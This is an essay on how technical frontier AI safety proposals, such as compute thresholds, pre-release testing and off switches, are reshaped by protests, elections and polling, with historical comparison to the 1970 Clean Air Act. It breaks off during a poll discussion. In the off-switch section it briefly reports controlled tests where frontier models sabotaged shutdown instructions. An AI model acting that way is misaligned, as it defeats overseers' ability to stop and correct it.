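# How technical AI safety proposals change when they enter mass politics

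## What frontier AI safety proposals ask for and how they reached a mass public

Frontier AI safety proposals are plans for keeping the most capable AI models from causing large-scale harm, mostly by placing duties on the companies that build them. Researchers, company staff and officials wrote the early ones for readers much like themselves, so the proposals rely on counts of arithmetic operations, sets of tests and reporting deadlines. In 2025 and 2026 people also began to march and vote over AI, with shorter demands to ban it, pause it, protect jobs or protect children. Some policy writers expect this wider audience to produce worse rules, which cover the wrong things or keep their names but lose their original requirements.

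### Which models the rules cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. (Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its output.) Definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Nobody can apply either definition until a model has been built and tested, so a regulator who wants to know in advance which companies to watch needs something easier to measure.

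A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. It is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (quoted in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly harm on the scale of a whole society, once its training passes 10^25 operations. The European threshold is in force, but President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

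Numbers of this size mean little until one turns them into machines and days. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, "useful" because chips lose time waiting for data. Then 100,000 chips, or 10^5, perform:

- 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second together
- 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the American threshold
- 1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 11.6 days

The European threshold is a tenth as high, and the same chips would pass it in about 28 hours.

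Real training runs have been slower. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Dividing that by the total chip time gives about 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, a tenth of the illustrative figure. The later H100 chip is about three times as good as the A100, according to the same article, and at that speed 100,000 chips would take about 38 days to reach 10^26 operations.

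The threshold counts total operations, but people often mistake it for a speed because FLOP, the number of operations, looks almost the same as FLOPS, operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses both, with 10^25 FLOP as a possible ceiling on a training run and 10^20 FLOPS, the speed of the imaginary cluster above, as a possible limit on a computing cluster. Experts make the mistake too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry schemes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations per second while listing thresholds that count totals. Under that definition, a threshold of 10^26 would be a million times the speed of the example cluster and would apply to nobody.

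The amount of computation used to train a model is a proxy for how capable the model is likely to be, and so for how dangerous it might be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that this proxy is convenient because there are fairly authoritative ways to measure computation, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. The report warns against using it alone, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation and the measure doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats it as an initial filter, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) as a useful pre-screen, for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

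The computation threshold can be hard for outsiders to apply, even as a filter. CSIS, citing Epoch AI, lists GPT-4.5 among three models above 10^26 as of May 2026, but a table that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 puts it at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates of computation from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The first publicly documented model above 10^26 that Epoch AI found was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after the American order was revoked.

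### What developers would have to do

Crossing a threshold triggers duties, most commonly to write and publish a safety framework. In this document, the developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes each as setting capability levels that require stronger security and tighter controls on release. CSIS found a duty to publish a framework, often in redacted form, in every scheme it compared.

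A framework depends on evaluations, the tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour that a developer or an outside body runs before release. The American state bills in the CSIS comparison all cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control. Most also cover the risk that people lose control of the model itself. An evaluation regime sets in advance what a developer must test for and what follows from a bad result. There is disagreement about who should do the testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the EU's code of practice for these models, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary, and five companies have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal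 body. A June 2026 executive order left participation to the companies, even after alarm over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software vulnerabilities by itself.

Incident reporting requires developers to tell an authority about serious safety failures within a fixed time. The EU's code sets the deadline by the type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Several American state measures normally allow fifteen days, but only 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

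Licensing is the strictest of these measures because a developer needs permission before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a version in which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023. CSIS reports that American states have since passed less strict laws, close to the companies' existing practices, while the strictest bills failed.

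### Schattschneider and the scope of conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of what happens when a dispute among insiders acquires an audience. He used "scope of conflict" to mean how many people take part in a dispute, and which people. His address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), gives the example of Tom and Dick, who are quarrelling when Harry steps in. Whatever Harry does, the quarrel changes, because the balance of forces changes whenever the number of people does.

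The side that is winning a fight among a few people therefore wants to keep others out, and ideas such as free enterprise, privacy and localism help it to do so. The losing side has reason to draw more people in and appeal to public authority. *The Semisovereign People* (1960), his book developing the argument, describes every fight as involving the few who are fighting and the crowd that gathers round them. The crowd may be a hundred times as large, is never really neutral, and is as likely as not to decide the outcome.

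In "The Displacement of Conflicts," the fourth chapter of his book, Schattschneider (1960) draws a circle for the whole electorate and cuts it with two different lines. Each line divides the same people differently, so the contest has a different subject and a different winner. In AI policy, for example, an engineer at an AI company who wants compulsory testing is an ally of safety campaigners when the question is testing, but is on the other side when the question becomes whether technology companies are driving up a town's electricity bills. Schattschneider thought a larger, irrelevant quarrel that drew the public's attention away threatened a faction more than its declared opponents did.

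He offered this as a way of looking at politics, and said that a point of view "is not something that can be proved". It does not imply that the crowd chooses badly. In his account of democracy, competing leaders and organisations define the alternatives in a way that lets the public take part in choosing, which gives those leaders and organisations a good deal of influence.

### From the laboratories to the ballot, 2023 to 2026

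In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems, and more than 33,000 people signed it. Governments and AI companies did the more detailed work. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, around the time the British government hosted an AI safety summit. Leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the EU enacted its AI Act the next month. The group of people doing this work was small. CSIS notes that Bengio backed California's S.B. 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier models, and began chairing a working group on the EU's code soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU code and the report on AI policy that Newsom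 then commissioned.

Safety advocates then began to lose influence in government. Trump revoked the Biden order, and his administration opposed state regulation of AI. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the gains from the movement's "inside game" in government had proved fragile, and some activists had begun to use protests and hunger strikes to reach a wider public. One of them, Michael Trazzi, went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he had found a small, brief protest frustrating and wanted to do something harder to ignore. Schattschneider would have predicted roughly this turn to protest from a losing side, although many people in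 the field opposed it.

Safety groups drew modest crowds. More than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, and nearly 200 marched in San Francisco in March. Many more people came to the issue through other causes. The newsletter jasmi.news reported in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) that by late March labour unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were hurrying to produce AI plans. It predicted that most people in the debate would from then on care about AI because of what it meant for causes they already held. On 23 May demonstrators gathered at the Utah state Capitol to oppose a data centre. By June, Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, were reporting tens of millions of dollars in election spending for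 and against AI.

The autumn campaign for Congress and state offices brought AI into television advertising. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, against two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns for that message and wants Democrats to keep using it, so its interpretation of the count deserves more caution than the count itself. The most common theme was the industry's link to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Curi's *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, on the AI industry's side, and Public First, among its best-funded opponents, spent more than $50 million through affiliated groups in nearly 50 races, on advertisements that largely avoided AI.

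*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and that groups spending on behalf of the AI industry struggled to turn their money into victories. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, although only 1% of respondents in one post-election poll named AI as the issue that drove their vote.

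### Four simple demands

A simple demand is one that a person can state in a sentence and understand without technical knowledge. Four such demands recur in the protests and campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

A ban forbids an activity outright, with no end date. Proposed bans vary widely in what they cover. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Matt Little, running for the House in Minnesota, wanted a national ban on building data centres.

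A pause stops an activity for a set time or until some condition holds. The London marchers asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international regulation. The San Francisco organisers wanted companies to commit to stopping if the risks became too great. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that they made the halt conditional on all the leading laboratories stopping together. A local moratorium on data centres is also a pause, but on construction. Of the four demands, a pause is the closest to the technical proposals, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use a compute threshold to trigger one.

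Job protections aim to keep employers from replacing workers with AI, or to help the workers they do replace. The proposals still lack detail. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a post-election panel that there was no robust set of policy answers yet. He mentioned retraining and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that it would be hard to establish when automation had caused a job loss.

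Child safety rules limit what AI companies may offer to minors or do with them, for example by requiring age checks on chatbots. They usually apply to a product and its users, regardless of how large the training run was. Protecting children was a theme of the 2026 advertisements. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the same panel that he understood the idea of starting with kids, but that AI was moving too fast to regulate one issue at a time. He wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

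## What precision means and why a wider public is said to cost it

A court could not enforce the slogan "Pause AI" until someone wrote down which companies must stop, how an inspector would know that they had stopped, and when they could start again. Critics of mass politics expect legislators to write those details badly or leave them out. Judging whether the critics are right requires a definition of precision that can be applied to an actual rule.

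### The five things a precise rule settles

A rule is precise to the degree that it settles five things:

1. which systems it covers
2. what test applies to them
3. what result triggers action
4. who decides
5. what follows

Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the developer to compare two groups of volunteers with no training in biology, one using the model and one using only a search engine, on the planning steps for making a dangerous pathogen. If the group using the model does at least twice as well, a federal office that has seen the raw results must say so, and the developer must withhold the model until it passes a new test. People could object to every part of this invented law, but a company would know what it had to do. A law that said only "AI companies must make sure their products are safe" would leave almost everything undecided,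 and lawyers would have to argue it out after something had gone wrong.

People often confuse precision with strictness, which is how much a rule forbids or demands. Matt Little's national ban on building data centres would be about as strict as a rule on that subject can be, and it could also be precise. Its drafters would need to define a data centre, perhaps by how much electricity it draws, so that the ban didn't cover a university's server room. After that, the permit office would reject every application, with no safety test to argue over. Abdul El-Sayed's ban on superintelligence is equally strict, but nothing can trigger it until experts agree on a test for when a system is superintelligent.

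Precision is also different from complexity. The EU code's two-day deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure takes one line to state, but it is more precise than many long statutes.

The last distinction, between precision and accuracy, matters most for compute thresholds. A rule is accurate if what it measures is a good guide to what it is meant to control. A threshold of 10^26 operations is precise because the number means the same to everyone. But a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations would be nearly indistinguishable from one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, and the law would cover only the second. A developer could also train a smaller model and have it do far more computation for each answer, which can make it more capable without adding to the training total. So a compute threshold can be exact and still be a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler allow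 for this by treating the threshold as an initial filter.

A statute doesn't have to specify all five items itself. Congress can tell an agency to set the test by a certain date and revise it later, which settles who decides and postpones the rest. That differs from a law that omits the test and assigns nobody to write it. Because details can be filled in later, a vague slogan is weak evidence of what rule legislators will eventually make from it.

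### Three meanings of an off switch

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, asked likely American voters whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 86% agreed. The institute's paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the question named no mechanism. It describes three places where a mechanism could act: the specialised chips that train and run the systems, the deployed model itself, and the data centre's power, network connections and buildings.

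Each of these would make a different law. The table gives one possible way of filling in the five items for each.

| | Chips | Deployed model | Power and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Large clusters of advanced AI chips | Models above a set level of ability that a company offers to customers | Data centres above a set electrical capacity |
| What test | An automatic check that each chip is licensed and running approved work | Monitoring of the model for dangerous use or behaviour | A timed drill in cutting power and network connections |
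| What result | A chip fails the check, or its licence lapses | The monitors confirm a serious incident | The operator fails the drill, or an emergency begins |
| Who decides | A government licensing office | The developer, with a regulator able to overrule it | An emergency authority, subject to a court |
| What follows | The chips stop working | The developer restricts the model, then cuts off all access | The operator improves its procedures, or shuts the site down |

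The choice among these three methods matters because each has different limits. Chip controls could stop a company before it finished training a model, but only if manufacturers built in the checking mechanism, and they wouldn't affect chips already sold without it. Companies can already cut off access to a deployed model, but that wouldn't reach stolen or downloaded copies. Cutting power to a building could also shut down a hospital's records system, and another copy of the model might still be running in a different country.

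The word "guaranteed" is also ambiguous. The institute justified its question by citing controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged shutdown instructions, and academic work that treats reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. If legislators took the word literally, the off switch would become a ban on the most powerful systems unless developers could prove that their models would always accept being shut down, whereas on a looser reading an ordinary circuit breaker might be enough. The poll is good evidence that voters want someone to be able to stop these systems, but supporters of any of the three laws, or of the circuit breaker, could cite the same 86%.

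### Leicht's case against a mass movement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay of 2025, built an argument on this gap between what people support and what a useful rule would contain. He has no complaint about public opinion, and counts "latent authentic political support" as one of the field's two main assets, along with its credibility among experts. His target is the attempt by safety advocates to organise that support into a movement. The part of his argument that concerns the content of rules has four premises:

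1. The supporters of such a movement would have mixed motives.
2. A movement holds together only around simple, fixed demands.
3. Useful AI rules have to change as the technology changes.
4. Legislators answer to what supporters can see and reward.

If all four are true, the movement will either campaign for outdated rules or settle for a general demand for "AI regulation", which legislators can satisfy with laws that do little for safety.

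Leicht doubts that many people would join a movement over complicated arguments about losing control of AI. He expects organisers to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. Events have largely proved him right. In 2026, jasmi.news observed that people who cared a lot about AI no longer necessarily knew a lot about it, and that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they can find, such as a moratorium on data centres.

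Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First accepts the premise and draws the opposite conclusion. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. Leicht's own example, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, supports McCoy, because it won with supporters who wanted to leave for very different reasons. A survey of members and marchers can show that their motives are mixed, but not that mixed motives lead to bad laws, because people can vote for the same text for different reasons.

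The premise about fixed demands is weaker. Leicht argues that members judge a movement by whether it wins what it asked for, so a change of demand looks like betrayal and splits the membership. He notes that the Leave coalition didn't transfer to another issue, and that UKIP, the party most associated with it, did badly after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later rebuilt much of that following in another party, Reform UK, largely around immigration. *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a federal study of pollution policy by the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, reports that the Sierra Club also changed its focus. It had been far more concerned with wildlife and forests than with dirty air, but moved towards the popular issues of the day as its membership grew. This example also partly supports Leicht, because the new members helped cause the shift,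 and he fears this kind of capture. Researchers could test the premise by recording what movements ask for over ten or twenty years.

A simple demand can also come with a long text. A reader commenting on *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply to a later essay by Leicht, pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws protecting humanity, workers and the environment. That clause addresses a concern of safety specialists, although it would need much more work to define which laws qualify and who decides.

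Leicht makes the stronger case on the need for rules to change. He lists several things that affect which policies are useful, including the strength of Chinese models and how computation is divided between training a model and running it. He thinks a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. The EU has been able to keep its 10^25 threshold, however, because crossing it brings extra duties and doesn't stop the training. The European Commission can also amend the number. A movement could therefore ask for "tests before release" for twenty years while an agency rewrote the tests, provided that legislators agreed to delegate and the agency had competent staff. Applying the thresholds proposed in 2023 to the models of 2026 would test whether rules do need to change.

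Leicht's last premise concerns incentives. When a policy organisation points to a movement, it is telling a legislator that the movement's members will reward a particular vote. The less the policy has to do with what those members care about, the more easily the legislator can offer them something else. It is also hard to see whether AI safety policies are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody has a similar count for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

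Leicht describes with approval a case that is awkward for this premise. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which he attributes to their belief that grassroots opposition was genuine. The subject was dry, and the senators were responding to a public mood that no safety group had organised. But removing a clause is the easiest thing for an aroused public to achieve, because nobody has to agree on a test or a trigger. It would be better to check the premise by comparing the laws that legislators write when the public is watching with those they write when it isn't.

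Leicht's conclusion depends most on comparing a world with a movement to a world without one, which nobody can do directly. McCoy thinks doing without a movement is no longer an option, because Congress will act on AI one way or another and whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. Instead of a movement, Leicht prefers a set of narrow organisations, each speaking for a particular constituency.

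His two other worries concern reputation more than the content of rules. Money from safety funders could make real public support look manufactured, and opponents could blame the whole field for the worst behaviour of its protesters.

### The Clean Air Act beyond known capability

Congress wrote the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act while a large public was watching. In May 1969, 1% of Americans in an Opinion Research Corporation poll named pollution among the most important domestic problems. By May 1971, 25% did. The first Earth Day fell between the two polls, in April 1970, and Congress closed for the day because so many politicians were out giving speeches.

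The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations describes how the politicians then competed to propose the toughest bill. In March 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie, who had led on pollution for years, introduced a modest bill to clarify and slightly extend federal powers. President Nixon, who thought he might face Muskie in the 1972 election, had just proposed federal emission limits that Muskie had long opposed. The House went further than Nixon, giving officials 30 days to set air quality standards where his bill gave them six months. In May an organisation run by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a report suggesting that Muskie should perhaps resign as chairman of his subcommittee. By September Muskie was backing a bill tougher than Nixon's or the House's, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

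Legislators normally adjust an existing policy after asking what is technically feasible and what the regulated companies will accept. The political scientist Charles O. Jones argued that legislators working on air pollution in 1970 instead tried to guess what would satisfy an indistinct public that seemed to want strong action, and no small change looked safe. He called this "speculative augmentation". Because a majority for action already existed, "a policy had to be constructed for a majority". *Air pollution and contemporary environmental politics* (1973) calls the result "policy beyond capability" and warns that it is risky and may be difficult to enforce.

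The rule for cars was nevertheless very precise and included all five items. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars. The agency's administrator could suspend the standard for one year, and a manufacturer that failed to meet it could not sell new cars.

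By contrast, Congress drafted the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969 with little public interest or lobbying. Its stated purposes included encouraging "productive and enjoyable harmony between man and his environment", and the courts had to work out much of what it required. On this evidence, the law Congress passed under public attention in 1970 was the more exact one, though Congress gave up feasibility.

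It gave that up knowingly. When Senator Robert Griffin asked whether the committee had held hearings on the likelihood of meeting the 1975 deadline, Muskie said it had not held any on that date. He told Griffin that the deadline rested on public health and that the companies could come back if they couldn't meet it. Downing and Brady (1978) report in *Implementing the Clean Air Act* that the administration had wanted the same limits for 1980. One person they interviewed, who worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, believed the committee's staff chose 1975 to make Muskie look tougher. Given his employer, his account of the motive needs some caution.

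The deadlines slipped. The administrator suspended the 1975 car standards for a year after the manufacturers went to court, and Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977. The 1977 delay put off the next reductions until at least 1981, a year later than the administration's original date. The states were supposed to meet the national air quality standards by mid-1975, or by mid-1977 with an extension, but in the summer of 1977 most urban areas were still in violation. Jones expected something like this. He argued that regulators can force companies to comply while the public backs them, but have to bargain once interest fades, and by then they have rules they wrote without the companies' cooperation.

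Downing and Brady put more of the blame on how officials tried to meet the targets. The EPA estimated how much pollution had to be cut, assigned technical fixes to polluters until the estimated cuts added up to that amount, and then stopped. If one fix worked less well than expected, the area missed the standard, and it was politically very hard to ask polluters who had complied to do more. The estimates were also less certain than they looked. A different technique for measuring air quality could have reduced the number of major cities counted as violating the smog standard in 1977 from 22 to 10. This false precision came from officials and their technical advisers, and the public played no part in it.

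The 1970 Clean Air Act nonetheless achieved a great deal. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* estimates that without the 1970 and 1977 laws, and the state and local programmes that came with them, 205,000 more Americans would have died early by 1990. Its central estimate of the benefits is $22 trillion, about 42 times the $523 billion cost, and its lowest is $6 trillion, more than 11 times the cost. But the EPA was assessing its own work, and it compared the actual record with a hypothetical country that had none of these controls. It did not estimate what Muskie's modest bill of March 1970 would have achieved. The 1967 law, which drew less public attention, is some guide to that, and it had gone badly. After three years only 21 states had submitted plans, and Washington had approved none of them.

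Cars did eventually get much cleaner. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026) puts the improvement since 1970 at 99%, and credits the catalytic converter and California's early use of its power to set tougher standards than the federal ones.

Two features of the federal law helped it survive its overreach. First, Congress set the emissions limits and left the method to the companies, which is why Equitable Growth (2016) treats the law as probably the most famous American example of "technology-forcing" regulation. Second, the law allowed a one-year suspension of the deadline. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* shows that the EPA carried out technical assessments and held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to grant one, so the argument over the deadline also produced knowledge.

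A law mandating a guaranteed off switch would, like the 1970 car standard, require something that engineers can't yet deliver. With cars, an inspector could sample the exhaust and tell whether the manufacturer had succeeded, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will accept shutdown in every situation. A regulator could therefore neither confirm success nor judge fairly how much more time a developer needed.

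### Salience and complexity

Jones explained one surge of public attention. William Gormley, another political scientist, proposed in 1986 that the politics of regulation varies more generally with two properties of an issue. Salience is how much attention the public pays to it, and complexity is how much specialist knowledge a person needs to deal with it. He named four patterns, each with its own participants, criteria for choosing and characteristic failures:

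| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Street-level politics | Board room politics |
| High salience | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |

Frontier AI safety began in the board room, where specialists, officials and companies can settle things largely among themselves. Rising attention moves it towards the operating room, where politicians have a reason to step in because voters care, but still need people who understand the subject. This type of politics therefore implies a contest over who directs the experts, and gives no reason to expect them to disappear. The Clean Air Act fits reasonably well, since Congress fixed the 90% cut and the EPA then spent years on the technical assessments.

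Whether an issue is complex depends partly on which question people are asking. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is complex however many people are interested in it. Residents can argue at a public meeting about whether their town should allow a data centre next to a school, so that question belongs in the hearing room. When Schattschneider's crowd redraws the line of conflict, it may also move AI from the complex type to the hearing-room type, and then the specialists do lose their place. Leicht's fears apply much more to this shift than to rising salience alone.

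Experts simplify too. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006), a conference paper from a study of lobbying in Washington, found that the professionals working on each issue shared deep knowledge of it but still lined up in "extremely simple patterns of conflict". Technical AI proposals would have lost some of their distinctions in Congress even without public involvement.

Public attention does seem to directly affect one of the five items, who decides. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) examined American laws from 1947 to 1992 that gave policymaking authority to the executive branch. In the policy areas that people most often named to Gallup as the country's most important problem, Congress gave agencies less discretion and was more likely to insulate them from political control. Public attention predicted this far better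 than conflict between Congress and the president, the usual explanation.

When Congress delegates less, it has to write more of the test and the trigger into the statute. The law may then be more precise when it passes but harder to correct later, which is a serious drawback if Leicht is right about how quickly useful AI rules change. But Lavertu's result concerns issues that stay important to the public over the long term. Once he accounted for long-term importance, the level of attention at the time a law passed predicted little or nothing. AI has become prominent quickly, but it drove few votes in 2026, and it may not yet be an issue on which Congress insists on writing the details itself.

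## Whether the public prefers simple demands to technical ones

The case against a mass movement rests partly on the claim that ordinary people want a ban or a pause and care little about tests and thresholds. If that is true, legislators who follow public opinion will write blunter laws than specialists would. But if most people would choose tests when offered them, organisers and legislators deserve more of the blame for blunt laws. Many polls on AI can't distinguish these cases because pollsters ask whether people support a single policy without offering alternatives.

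### A ban, standards or no rules

The AI Policy Institute did offer alternatives in its June 2026 survey, the one in which 86% wanted an off switch. It asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Three policies met each other in turn:

- Under mandatory standards, companies must take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails against making bioweapons and against AI escaping human control.
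- Under a ban, nobody may build systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.
- Under no regulation, users alone answer for anything illegal they do with AI.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

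Voters as a whole ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was standards. So at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but did not choose it over standards. These voters supported the ban as a way to reject having no regulation, which is also the institute's conclusion.

The ranking also makes the ban a popular fallback. If the AI industry defeated every set of standards in Congress, voters would be left to choose between a ban and the only option it beats, and they prefer the ban by more than three to one.

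It is less clear that the winning policy was the technical one. The institute's standards cover "the most advanced models" and name two dangers, but they don't specify a test, what result would trigger action, who would decide, or what the consequence would be. The ban, which is temporary and so better described as a pause, covers anything more powerful than today's systems. It sets a condition for lifting it, though nobody has agreed what proof of safety would look like. By the definition of precision used earlier, the two policies are about equally vague, and each fits in a sentence. The result shows that these voters preferred a moderate rule to a severe one, but not that they preferred a technical rule to a simple one. Leicht could even cite the 66% as evidence for his argument, since it is support for the kind of general demand he fears.

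The institute's other questions dealt more directly with how a rule would work. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards led by government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. They chose a formal review like the one for new drugs over a lighter approach by 68% to 20%. Asked simply whether they supported mandatory safety testing before release, 71% said yes and 13% said no. The institute had asked about a stricter system in a January 2025 poll for Transformer, which the advocacy group Public Citizen includes in a compilation. In that poll, 73% favoured safety standards combined with approval by a government board before release, which amounts to licensing. People do not seem to be put off by procedure, at least when it is described in a sentence or two.

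### Who paid, who answered and what they read

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group that wants politicians to act on catastrophic risks from AI, and it has described its role as filling the need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. The option closest to its own position won every time. To its credit, it published the full wording of its questions and set each option against what it considered the strongest objection. The risks and costs it named included bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, which are reasons to regulate, and slower innovation, which is a reason not to.

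The respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, supplied by Cint Exchange. The institute weighted its sample to match the electorate on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much time a person spends online. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points either way, covers only random sampling error. In 2023 the institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers, but YouGov also relies on volunteers. These limits make the exact figures doubtful, though they could not plausibly turn a 45-point lead for standards over a ban into a deficit.

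Support also depends on how the question is asked. The three highest figures in the survey, between 82% and 86%, all came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. One of these statements was about an off switch, which could mean several different laws. When people had to give something up to choose oversight, the share choosing it ranged from 62% to 78%.

### The same data centre with and without safeguards

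The institute ran a similar test on local data centres, where the demand for a ban has had the most success. Given a choice between a data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, 57% chose no data centre and 21% chose to allow it. The institute then kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative, so that the centre's AI systems would be subject to safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and job protections such as retraining. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre with safeguards.

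The 19-point fall from changing the alternative is large and repeats the pattern of the national questions. The new majority is less certain, because the gap was nine points and the institute's margin of error implies that chance alone could produce a gap of about eight in a sample of this size. The institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data centre with guardrails. Those shares fit the question that paired regulated with unregulated centres, which the regulated option won by 73% to 6%, but that question gave people who wanted no data centre no way to say so. When the alternative was a ban, fewer than half of all voters chose the regulated centre.

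More than a third still kept the ban, and the safeguards on offer may explain why. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people about a data centre in their own community. Only 11% supported it and 65% opposed it, with nearly half of all respondents strongly opposed. The opponents' reasons included the use of natural resources, disruption, distrust of the industry and higher utility bills. Of these concerns, the institute's safeguards address only distrust. A transparency rule for AI models does not protect a town's water supply. An experiment that offered limits on water use and a guarantee on electricity prices would be a fairer test of whether local opponents want a ban or better terms.

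Outside a survey, voters may not be offered the moderate option. A ballot measure typically asks them to choose between one restriction and the status quo, much like the survey question in which the ban won by 57% to 21%. Opponents of data centres won nearly all such contests in November 2026. Those results are compatible with a public that would accept regulated data centres, because few voters were offered that option. Schattschneider's point that leaders and organisations define the alternatives applies here.

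### How 64% can want a pause and 73% regulation

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, commissioned a survey that seems to favour the simple demand. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development.

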